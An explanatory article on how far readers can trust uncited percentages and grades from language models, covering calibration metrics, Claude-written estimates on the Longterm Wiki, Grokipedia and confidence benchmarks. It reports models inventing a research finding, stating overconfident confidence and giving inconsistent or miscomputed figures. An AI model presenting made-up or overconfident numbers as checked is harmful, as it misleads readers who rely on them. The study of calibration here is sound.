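# How reliable are the percentages and grades that language models give without a source?

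## What a model's percentage can mean, and how its reliability is measured

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text often contains numbers, such as a 70% chance of an appeal in a reply about a court case, or "quality 63/100" at the end of a comment on an essay. An uncited estimate is a percentage, probability or grade that a model produced and that appears without a source. How far a reader can rely on it depends on what kind of number it is and how accurate that model's earlier numbers of the same kind have been.

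In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter Slow AI, asked Claude to summarise a research paper. The summary credited the paper with proving that poetry boosts memory by 27%. As Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the mistake was easy to catch because Illingworth had written the paper with Jack. *Rhyme and reason* describes poetry workshops about environmental change with two community groups, in which fifteen people in Manchester and eleven in Bristol wrote poems. The researchers interpreted the poems to learn how the writers experienced environmental change, and expressly did not try to show any change in behaviour. The study never looked at memory and, by Illingworth's account, does not contain the figure 27%. The summary also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018.

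This is one anecdote about a model that newer ones have replaced, and Illingworth reports that things have become much better since. It doesn't show how often models do this. It is useful for the remark that a figure such as 27% "makes a sentence feel checked". Someone who did not know the paper could not have caught the error from the summary alone, because a "27%" in a model's text can come about in several different ways.

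A model's percentage may be a figure from its training data, given without its source. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave Angelina Jolie, presumably from data on women with a particular gene mutation. A model that writes "87%" in an article about Jolie may be reproducing that figure, and a patient reader can find its source.

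A model's percentage may be an estimate of something that people have measured or could measure, such as the share of adults in a country who smoke. The model produces the estimate without looking up the statistic. The error is the difference, in percentage points, between the estimate and the true value.

A forecast of "27%" for a merger is a claim about the chance that it will go through. The merger will either happen or not, and until then there is no true value to look up.

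Illingworth's 27% was an invented finding, a memory gain reported as measured when nobody had measured it. The study did not look at memory, so there is no correct value to compare the figure with. Even if poetry did improve memory by 27%, the sentence about the paper would still be false, so better general knowledge about poetry and memory would not have fixed it.

Grammar gives some hint, since forecasts tend to use "will" and findings tend to use "showed" or "proved". But a model can phrase a guess as a finding, which is roughly what happened here. Grades fit none of these descriptions well, because there is often no agreed quantity for "63/100" to match.

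### How a model produces a percentage

A model generates a percentage the same way it generates other text, one token at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words or digits. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose the reply has got as far as "Confidence:". In the set-up of *ConfTuner* (2025), a paper on training models to express their confidence, the next token is a whole number from 0 to 100. Each candidate number i has a raw score fᵢ, and its probability relative to the other candidates is

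qᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), with j running from 0 to 100.

Before writing a percentage, the model might assign a probability of one half to "90", one third to "95" and the rest to lower numbers. The reader sees "90%" but not the probability of one half, which is the chance that the model would write "90" rather than a degree of confidence in the claim.

Some models write the digits one by one. "95%" is then a "9" followed by a "5", each with its own probabilities, and Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, use this to recover a finer number. They average over the digits that the model might have written:

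Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d), with d running from 0 to 9.

Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave only eight different percentages across an entire dataset, and more than half of its answers carried exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's percentages bunched in the same way. Averaging over the digits produced several hundred or more different values per dataset, but these finer numbers separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better. The second digit of a written "95%" therefore deserves little weight, because the figure is closer to a habitual word for "high" than to a measurement that can distinguish 95 from 93.

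When researchers set a stated probability (the "95%" in the text) against a token probability, they usually mean the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. For an answer y of several tokens, following a question x, this is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, its probability is their product, 0.54. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, here about 0.73. The percentage the model then writes need not match this figure. Token probability applies to a particular wording, while the stated percentage applies to whether the answer is correct. If the model's token probability is split between "USA" and "United States", each gets a lower probability, even though a high stated percentage may be justified because both are correct.

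An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it, so there is no single value for the stated probability to match. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question sets and changed only the text before each answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers by score changed too, and in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text reversed whether the stated or the token probability looked better calibrated.

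Researchers are still studying what the stated number reflects. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found a confidence signal inside Google's Gemma 3 27B at the line break right after the answer, before the model writes its confidence. They copied the internal state at that line break from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also carried information that the token probabilities lacked, which the team interpreted as a richer evaluation of the answer's quality.

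Two studies give reason not to assume that a written "90%" reports a model's internal probability of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then separately choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence shared with token probability, the remainder still predicted the choice but was almost useless for predicting correctness. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that in three small open models, the internal signal that tracked how often the model got a question right barely overlapped with the signal for the confidence it would state. The work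 on internals covers only open models of at most about 30 billion parameters, so it may not describe the largest commercial systems.

### Why it takes a batch

Höltgen asks how a prediction of 0.6 differs from one of 0.9, given that the event either happens or doesn't. A single outcome does little to distinguish them. If the event happens, that supports 0.9 over 0.6 by a ratio of only 3 to 2. If it doesn't, that supports 0.6 over 0.9 by 4 to 1, which is stronger evidence but not conclusive, because events with a 90% chance should still fail to happen one time in ten. A single outcome can refute only a prediction of 0% or 100%.

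If a source of probabilities is reliable, about 60 of every 100 events it rates at 0.6 should happen, and about 90 of every 100 it rates at 0.9. Reliability therefore describes a source's probabilities as a group.

Errors are easier to catch in figures that report a measurement. Official statistics can show that an estimated smoking rate is off by ten percentage points, and the poetry paper shows that the 27% is wrong. But finding one figure right or wrong is little evidence of whether the same model's next figure will be right.

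### Calibration and its error

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states the condition formally. With p for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the thing is true or happens, 0 if not), a predictor is perfectly calibrated if

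E[y | p = v] = v for every value v that it uses.

Calibration requires that, among all cases where a model gives the probability v, the average outcome is v. Höltgen uses a looser version, in which the probabilities in a set must add up to the number of events that occur, Σpᵢ = Σyᵢ.

Suppose a model gives 20 claims a probability of 90% each, and 15 of them prove true. If the probabilities were accurate, the expected number of true claims would be 18. The observed frequency is 75%, which is 15 percentage points below the stated probability. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated source would do this badly or worse about 4 times in 100, so the result suggests that the model is overconfident but doesn't prove it.

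Real batches mix many stated values. The usual procedure sorts the predictions into bins (80 to 90%, 90 to 100% and so on) and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard formula for this expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of the bin's predictions that proved true, and conf is their average stated probability. With all 20 claims in one bin, the example gives 0.15. The result depends on the bin boundaries, which papers rarely justify.

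### The Brier score and the base rate

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each probability and its outcome, and lower is better:

BS = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the example each of the 15 true claims contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 5 false ones (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 4.2, and dividing by 20 gives 0.21. Had the model written 75% every time, the true claims would have contributed 0.0625 each and the false ones 0.5625, for a score of 0.1875. The difference between the two scores, 0.0225, is exactly the square of the 15-point gap. In general, a source that gives the same probability p to everything, when a share b proves true, scores

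BS = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is zero when p equals b, so the best single number to repeat is b, the base rate, which is how often the thing occurs in the relevant group of cases. In the example, the base rate was known only afterwards. To write 75% in advance, the model would have needed some estimate of how often claims like these are true.

Someone has to choose "the relevant group". Jolie's 87% is a frequency among women who carry a certain mutation. A doctor who had grouped her by age or family history instead would have found a different number. Höltgen argues that every probability depends in this way on which features of the case the predictor takes into account. A model that gives an estimate without a source usually doesn't name the group either. "A 30% chance of failure" could refer to all start-ups or only to software start-ups with outside funding, and the failure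 rates of these groups may be very different.

Scores depend on the base rate too, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. The second score looks very good but takes no skill beyond knowing that the events are rare. In a set split evenly between the two kinds of question, perfect predictions on the rare events lower the average score only to 0.125, while a moderate improvement on the questions about events that happen half the time, from 0.25 to 0.15, lowers it to about 0.1.

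### Discrimination

A source that gives each of the 20 claims a 75% probability is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help anyone find the five false ones. Discrimination is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 means sorting no better than chance.

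The model could instead give 90% to ten of the claims, nine of which are true, and 60% to the other ten, six of which are true. The total number of true claims is still fifteen.

| Probabilities for the same 20 claims | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 75% for all | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| 90% for ten (9 true), 60% for ten (6 true) | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
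| 98% and 68% for the same two groups | 0.08 | 0.1714 | 0.70 |

The last row adds eight points to every number in the row above. AUROC does not change, because it depends only on the order of the numbers. The Brier score gets slightly worse but is still much better than that of the perfectly calibrated 75%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the identity behind this, BS = CAL + UNC − REF. CAL is the penalty for miscalibration. UNC is the part that comes from the events themselves, b(1 − b), which is 0.1875 here. REF is the reward for probabilities that differ from the base rate in the right direction. For the third row, the Brier score is 0 + 0.1875 − 0.0225 = 0.165.

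A low calibration error alone is therefore not enough to show that a forecast is good. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. Giving each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This second list is visibly miscalibrated, since one in five of the 10% candidates won and none of the rest did, but anybody trying to guess the next Pope would prefer it. It also has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

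### Coherence

The other measures all need outcomes. Coherence, the agreement of a set of probabilities with the rules of probability, needs only the numbers. The probability of a claim and that of its negation must add up to 1. So must the probabilities of any list of outcomes of which exactly one will occur, and "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. A model that gives 60% to a merger going through and, when asked separately, 60% to its not going through has made a mistake somewhere, and nobody has to wait for the merger to find out. (The front-runner list above, taken literally, adds up to 97.5%. The "about" in front of the 0.5% covers the rest.)

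Passing this test shows very little about whether a model's percentages are accurate. Suppose a model gives each of the 20 claims a 10% chance of being true and a 90% chance of being false. Each pair adds up to 100%, so the model passes. But 15 of the claims are true, so its Brier score is 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

### Which batch

A model's good record on one batch of claims carries over to a new percentage only if the new claim is comparable with those in the batch. Suppose 10 of the 20 claims were about medicine and 10 about sport, and the model gave 75% for all of them. If every sports claim proved true but only half of the medical ones did, the model would be perfectly calibrated over all 20, yet a patient who relied on the medical percentages would be badly misled. Höltgen argues that people can use calibrated percentages to estimate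 how many events in a set will occur, but not which ones, so calibration helps with decisions only when they care about each event equally.

Most models have no public record of their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reported results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey, and note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did include calibration. Later releases dropped the practice, even though most benchmarks already record which answers were right and a calibration score requires only one more thing, the model's confidence in each answer.

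## The Longterm Wiki, a reference work with uncited estimates by Claude

Language models wrote every page of the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI safety and longtermism (the view that improving the far future should be a priority today). The wiki is a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small nonprofit that makes tools for estimation and forecasting. Ozzie Gooen, who runs the institute, produced the wiki mostly with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for about $3 to $6 per basic page and $10 to $30 for a nicer one. At those prices, the wiki's 2026 count of 778 pages would cost between $2,300 and $23,000.

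When introducing the wiki, Gooen warned that Claude estimates many of its percentages and letter grades, and that one without a citation "might well be a guess by Claude". An uncited figure on this wiki may therefore never have had a source, whereas elsewhere a reader might assume that an editor forgot to cite it.

The notice doesn't identify which figures are guesses, though. Claude may have remembered some figures from its training data, as with Angelina Jolie's 87%. The wiki also tries to represent roughly the median view among longtermists, so a percentage could be Claude's estimate of what they believe, which might be accurate even if their belief is wrong. Readers can also easily miss the notice. Gooen suggests having another language model summarise the interesting parts of the wiki, and the summary may repeat a percentage without the warning.

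### Why publish guesses

The emphasis on numeric estimates is deliberate. Gooen had Claude generate many small quantitative models, considers some better than others, and may convert the best into Squiggle, the institute's language for calculating with uncertain quantities. This is a sensible reason to write "30%" instead of "a fair share of new researchers". The number can go into a calculation, and somebody who knows better can replace it with 5% and see how the result changes.

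*Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more general argument for using numbers. A "30% chance of showers" informs people better than a "slight chance of showers" because they know what the number means. Weather forecasters are also very well calibrated, which the post attributes to ample feedback and the use of numbers. Its other example is the Superforecasters of Good Judgment Inc, who have outstanding track records and keep updating their probabilities.

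Claude's percentages are as clear as a weather forecaster's, but that doesn't make them as accurate. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and Good Judgment chose its forecasters by their results. A percentage that Claude writes on a wiki page gets no similar check unless somebody later compares it with an outcome, and for many of these percentages it is hard to say what the outcome would be.

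Another post on the same forum, *How to think about an uncertain future*, makes the case against. It concerns expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The post accepts using expected value to compare global health charities that have evidence behind them, but argues that it is often the wrong tool where uncertainty is high, as it is for most longtermist questions. For example, an outcome with enormous stakes might be given a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. The second makes the result a thousand times smaller, and there may be no evidence for choosing between them.

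A range expresses the uncertainty in a guess only if it is wide enough, and whoever guesses the middle of the range also has to guess its ends. The wiki's estimates of its own value are an example of this going wrong.

### Two estimates of the wiki's own value

Longterm Wiki's *LongtermWiki Impact Model*, last edited on 4 February 2026, estimates how much value the wiki creates per year by multiplying several rough guesses, a method called a Fermi estimate. The result is $100,000 to $500,000. According to the page, this is 50 to 100 times smaller than the $15 million to $40 million that another document on the wiki had suggested.

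The page lists four errors behind the higher figure: assuming that better information leads to better decisions, when people seldom change their behaviour because of information; ignoring what researchers would have learned elsewhere anyway; multiplying optimistic probabilities; and counting every decision the wiki might influence as improved. These are good reasons for a large reduction, but they give much less support to the particular range that replaced the old one.

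The new estimate starts from base rates, as careful forecasts do. One is that 3% of donors choose charities based on research into effectiveness. The page lists the source as "GiveWell surveys" (GiveWell evaluates charities), but it has no external links or footnotes, so a reader can't tell which survey it was, when it took place or whom it covered. Other entries in the source columns are just a surname and a year.

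The meaning of the 3% also changes within the page. It is first the share of donors who choose in a certain way. A few lines later it is the change in behaviour that GiveWell achieved among its audience, which is a different quantity, since some donors might have consulted such research without GiveWell. It then becomes the fraction of decisions that would change among AI safety funders who use the wiki. The page multiplies $30 million to $60 million of influenced funding by 3%, assumes that each changed decision is 20% better, and arrives at $200,000 to $400,000. It lists as a limitation that the GiveWell figure may not transfer to AI safety funding, but uses the figure in the calculation anyway.

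The largest contribution comes from helping new researchers get started, and there the page sets its base rate aside. Against the naive hope that researchers will use the wiki's introductory material, it quotes a figure from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice: about 0.1% of the people who engage with that advice make a significant change of plan. The estimate itself then assumes that the wiki reaches 20 to 40% of the roughly 200 people who enter the field each year and saves each of them a month and a half:

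(40 to 80 researchers) × 1.5 months × $8,000 per month × 0.5 = $240,000 to $480,000

The final 0.5 allows for what they would have learned anyway. Changing career is a much bigger step than reading a wiki, so 0.1% would be too pessimistic here. But the 20 to 40% is optimistic by the page's own description, and the page gives no data for it. The result is proportional to this figure, so if the wiki reached 2 to 4% of new researchers, this item would fall to between $24,000 and $48,000.

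The page also makes plainer mistakes. The central values for the four kinds of benefit it quantifies are $300,000, $200,000, $100,000 and $25,000. Its table correctly adds these to $625,000, but the headline range stops at $500,000. The page attributes the difference to "uncertainty and optimism bias" without showing how large a correction it made or why.

A fifth benefit, which the page leaves out of the total, is that the wiki might inspire somebody at an organisation such as Anthropic to build something similar. Claude gives ranges for four probabilities: that the relevant person sees the wiki (20 to 40%), finds it compelling (10 to 30%), is influenced by it (5 to 15%) and does something valuable as a result (50 to 70%). Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives

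0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.0126

or about 0.05% to 1.3%. The page has 0.5 to 5%, which is ten times too high at the bottom and about four times too high at the top. A reader can find this with a pocket calculator, which is a point in favour of publishing numbers together with their workings. If Claude had written only that inspiration was "unlikely but possible", there would have been nothing to check.

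The page gives several other percentages without showing how they were reached. A column headed "Current Belief" lists 20% for the claim that information changes funders' behaviour, 30% for AI safety being "information-constrained" and 50% for the wiki being able to maintain its quality. The page doesn't name the person or model that holds these beliefs. Nor does it define how much behaviour would have to change, or how much of its quality the wiki would have to keep, for the claims to count as true. Gooen's notice applies to numbers like these, and a reader can learn little from them except that Claude rated none of the three claims as likely.

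This is a single page, convenient because so much of its arithmetic is visible, so it can't establish an error rate for the rest of the wiki. The Longterm Wiki page also acknowledges a bias in assessing itself, with an incentive to give low estimates for credibility or high ones for motivation.

### How the wiki grades its pages

Each page also has a quality grade out of 100. Claude scores the page from 0 to 10 on focus, novelty, rigour, completeness, concreteness and actionability, and then sets the grade. The project doesn't let anyone enter a grade by hand. This stops editors from raising the grade of a favourite page, but also means that no human judgement goes into the grade directly.

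The impact model received 7 for focus, 6 for novelty, 7 for rigour, 5 for completeness, 7 for concreteness and 6 for actionability. These scores average 6.3 out of 10, but the quality grade is 55 out of 100, so the grade isn't simply their average and a reader can't reconstruct it from them. The 7 for rigour is hard to reconcile with a page that has no links to its evidence and a headline range that excludes its own total. Perhaps Claude was rewarding the use of base rates and the list of limitations. Without a published standard for what a 7 requires, it is difficult to argue that the score is wrong or to learn anything definite from it.

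Software also calculates a suggested grade for each page from its structure. The records behind each page give its numbers of words, tables, diagrams, sections, links and footnotes, along with a structural score. The impact model has 18 tables in about 2,100 words, and its suggested grade was 67, 12 points above Claude's. The gap was 37 points for the wiki's page about itself, for which Claude's grade was 63 and the suggested grade was 100.

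A structural check can detect that a page has plenty of tables but not whether the numbers in them are right, so it makes sense that Claude's grade can override it. Of the two numbers behind the 63, one measures layout and the other is a model's overall impression of text that a model wrote, so a reader shouldn't take the 63 as a compromise between two opinions about accuracy. Researchers have tested on other kinds of text whether such impressions agree with those of human experts.

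### What the dashboards count

The wiki publishes dashboards about its own weaknesses. One dashboard rates 122 of the 778 pages as high risk and flags 470 (60%) as "no-citations". At least 348 pages therefore have the flag without the high-risk rating, so a page that isn't rated high risk may still lack sources. Gooen's warning applies to every percentage on a page without citations. The counts here are snapshots from 2026, when the pages were still changing, and Gooen described the site as early and experimental.

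A second dashboard reports on 3,490 citations, each of which a language model compared with the source it pointed to.

| Model's verdict on the citation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,990 | 57.0% |
| Minor issues | 918 | 26.3% |
| Inaccurate | 284 | 8.1% |
| Unsupported by the source | 234 | 6.7% |
| Not verifiable | 64 | 1.8% |

The dashboard's headline figure, "83% accurate", counts citations with minor issues as accurate: (1,990 + 918) / 3,490 = 0.83. Without them the share is 57%. Both percentages are honest, and which one is more useful depends on what a minor issue is. If the wiki rounded 48.7% to "about half", the sentence is fine. If it gave last year's figure as this year's, the sentence may still be broadly right, but the error matters to someone who wants to use the number. For percentages in particular, 57% is the safer figure to keep in mind.

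Both shares depend on how accurately the model checked the citations. It may have passed citations that a careful person would reject, or rejected good ones because it misread a long document, and the totals don't show how often either happened. Someone could find out with fairly little work by rechecking a random hundred of the citations by hand. Until then, the 83% is partly a model's estimate, though it has a better basis than most numbers on the wiki because the model had sources to check.

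The check compares each cited sentence with its source, so the wiki's accuracy figure doesn't cover uncited estimates such as "20% true" or "quality 55". Claude could add a thousand bad uncited guesses without changing the figure, because none of them would be among the 3,490 pairs checked. Removing citations could even raise it. If an editor deleted the 284 inaccurate citations but kept the sentences, the figure would rise from 83% to 91%. Deleting the 234 unsupported citations too would bring it to 98%, with every false statement still on the page. Nothing suggests that the project does this.

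### A figure on the loose inside the wiki

The project's sites claim in several places that competition between AI companies has cut the time they spend on safety evaluations by 40 to 60%. *Racing Dynamics*, which the project's earlier site labelled a research report, says in its summary that the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off an acceleration that shortened evaluations by this much "across major labs". The sentence names no study or laboratory. *Racing Intensity*, on the same site, repeats the figure after the words "Evidence shows", also without naming the evidence.

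To measure such a reduction, somebody would need to define when an evaluation starts and ends, and know how long evaluations took at each company before and after the launch. *Racing Dynamics* does report that red-team assessments, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, shrank from 8–12 weeks to 2–4 weeks. But a drop from 8 weeks to 2 is a 75% cut, and a drop from 12 to 4 is a 67% cut. The reduction falls inside the range, at 50%, only if the shortest old duration, 8 weeks, is paired with the longest new one, 4 weeks. Red-teaming is only one part of safety evaluation, so both claims could be true if the other parts shrank much less, but the page's summary doesn't distinguish red-teaming from those other parts.

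The project's later site, Longterm Wiki, has a different number. The fact box on its *Racing Intensity* page lists safety timelines as "compressed 70-80% post-ChatGPT". An automatic summary on the page describes it as a placeholder with no actual content, so there is no article text to explain where the number came from. The box lists the duration of safety evaluations as a key measurement but gives no durations.

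An evaluation that used to take ten weeks would now take four to six weeks according to the first figure and two to three according to the second. These ranges don't overlap, so if both figures describe the same thing, at least one is wrong. Claude may have calculated the second from the red-teaming weeks, which would give roughly that result, but this is a guess.

The neighbouring figures have similar problems. *Racing Intensity* reports that safety budgets fell from 12% to 6% of research and development spending. *Racing Dynamics* reports that companies spend $100 billion on capabilities and $10 million on safety, a ratio of 10,000 to 1, whereas a 6% share would mean a ratio of about 16 to 1. The two figures are compatible only if they count very different kinds of spending, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a conflict.

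Safety evaluations may well have become shorter since 2022, but the wiki's figures are poor evidence of it. From the wiki alone, a reader can conclude only that Claude described the reduction as large and gave two different figures for its size. The repetition across three pages adds no support, because the pages belong to one project and the figures could easily have been copied from one page to another or from the same earlier guess. Dated accounts from the companies or their outside testers would be a better source for the number.

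### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's Grokipedia, launched on 27 October 2025, is a much larger encyclopedia produced by a language model. Musk's team told its chatbot, Grok, to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), a review for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, found that many articles were almost entirely copied from Wikipedia. Where the text differed, the new material often lacked references, had references that didn't support it, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims.

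The article on the Canadian singer Feist, for instance, had a new line saying that her father died in May 2021. It cited a ranking of Canadian indie rock songs that Vice had published in 2017, when he was still alive. A checker like the Longterm Wiki's should catch that, because it can compare the sentence with its source. It couldn't do so for Grokipedia's article on "Monday", a 96% match for the Wikipedia article, which had dropped all 22 of Wikipedia's references and left only a note that it was an adaptation. A reader can still find those references on Wikipedia, but a percentage that Claude made up has no earlier version with references to recover.

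Tuquero picked examples and did not estimate how often Grokipedia is wrong. Human checkers also make mistakes. PolitiFact first listed a correct Grokipedia statement about the Nobel ceremony as an error, then removed it with a correction dated 5 December 2025. Readers could not see what had changed in a Grokipedia article, and many articles carried the line "Fact-checked by Grok", which invites more trust than Gooen's warning does.

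Wikipedia's editors have a stricter policy than either project. On 24 November 2025, they adopted a guideline against using large language models to generate new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025).

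## How sure models say they are of their own answers

If a model answers a trivia question and says it is 90% sure, anyone with the answer key can check the answer. Researchers can therefore test this kind of percentage more easily than most others, and they have studied it the most.

### How a test works

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested fifteen commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Matthew ffrench-Constant wrote 200 multiple-choice questions without help from a language model, and the team kept them private so that they would not end up in training data. Fifty are calculations. Fifty describe physical scenes, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom, which somebody turns upside down onto a table. Fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. Nobody could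 know the answers to the last fifty without having been there. One asks for the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

After every question, the team gave the same instruction to answer with a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100 for confidence. They explained that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. They then marked each letter right or wrong and paired the result with the confidence as a fraction, such as 0.75 and "right" or 0.9 and "wrong". They calculated the Brier score and the calibration error from these pairs. Each model answered all 200 questions three times because its replies vary from one run to the next.

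OpenAI's models and the older Gemini models sometimes declined to quote from books, mostly on copyright grounds. When a reply had no usable letter, the team assigned it a random letter and a confidence of 25%. Leaving such replies out would have made the models that refuse hard questions most often look better than they are.

### The first studies

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) worked on teaching models to express uncertainty in words. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models whether their own answers were true and took the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately.

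Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise evidence that models that have only learned to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that post-training, which turns them into assistants, makes their calibration worse even when it makes their answers more accurate. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 documented this loss of calibration. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that an assistant's stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than its token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence is often too high, though less so in more capable models.

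### Results for recent models

The table gives some results from *ConfidenceBench*. The last column is the Brier score that each model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For an accuracy of b, that score is b(1 − b).

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
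| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the lowest (best) Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got more answers right, but Claude's percentages were more informative. They improved the score by 0.079 over giving the same percentage every time, compared with 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done just as well by writing 69% every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, would have done much better by writing 55%. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 did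 worse at low reasoning effort (0.141) than at standard (0.117) or high effort (0.121).

Models can also be underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, the strong models tended to give their confidence as 25%, the figure the instructions assigned to a guess, but they were right far more often than that. Perhaps the correct options were easier to guess than ffrench-Constant intended.

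The comparison with a human deserves little weight. It is based on one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The paper reports this person's accuracy as 88%, 92%, 56% and 28% in the four categories. Those figures average 66%, but the paper gives the overall accuracy as 70.5%.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports on two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in a test of question answering by AI agents. Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence of at least 90%. In the paper's "buried" condition, it did so for 118 of the 123 answers that had a numerical confidence. Those 118 answers had an average confidence of 98.4%, which implies about two errors, but 22 were wrong. Four of the five answers with lower confidence were also wrong. A lower percentage from Sol was therefore a useful warning, but most of its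 errors had a confidence of at least 90%. Fable 5's percentages varied more. They were close to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in the "buried" one.

The system cards that companies publish with new models measure factual reliability in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that the model must answer without searching the web. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports factual errors in conversations that users had flagged for such errors. Neither test compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

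Abstentions give some indication of whether a model can detect the limits of its knowledge. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among the tested models for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, but only 15th on a measure of how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining or saying it doesn't know.

### Confidence before an attempt

A model can also state its chance of solving a problem before it has tried. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics. The model chose conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and put a probability on each. It then worked on them for about three weeks, until 1 September 2026, using web search, computation and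 other copies of itself as reviewers. The team had every solution formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

After the team removed conjectures that were already solved or had no clear true-or-false statement, 87 remained. The probabilities the model gave for solving each one added up to about 54 expected solutions, but it found nine.

| Probability the model gave | Conjectures | Solved |
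|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

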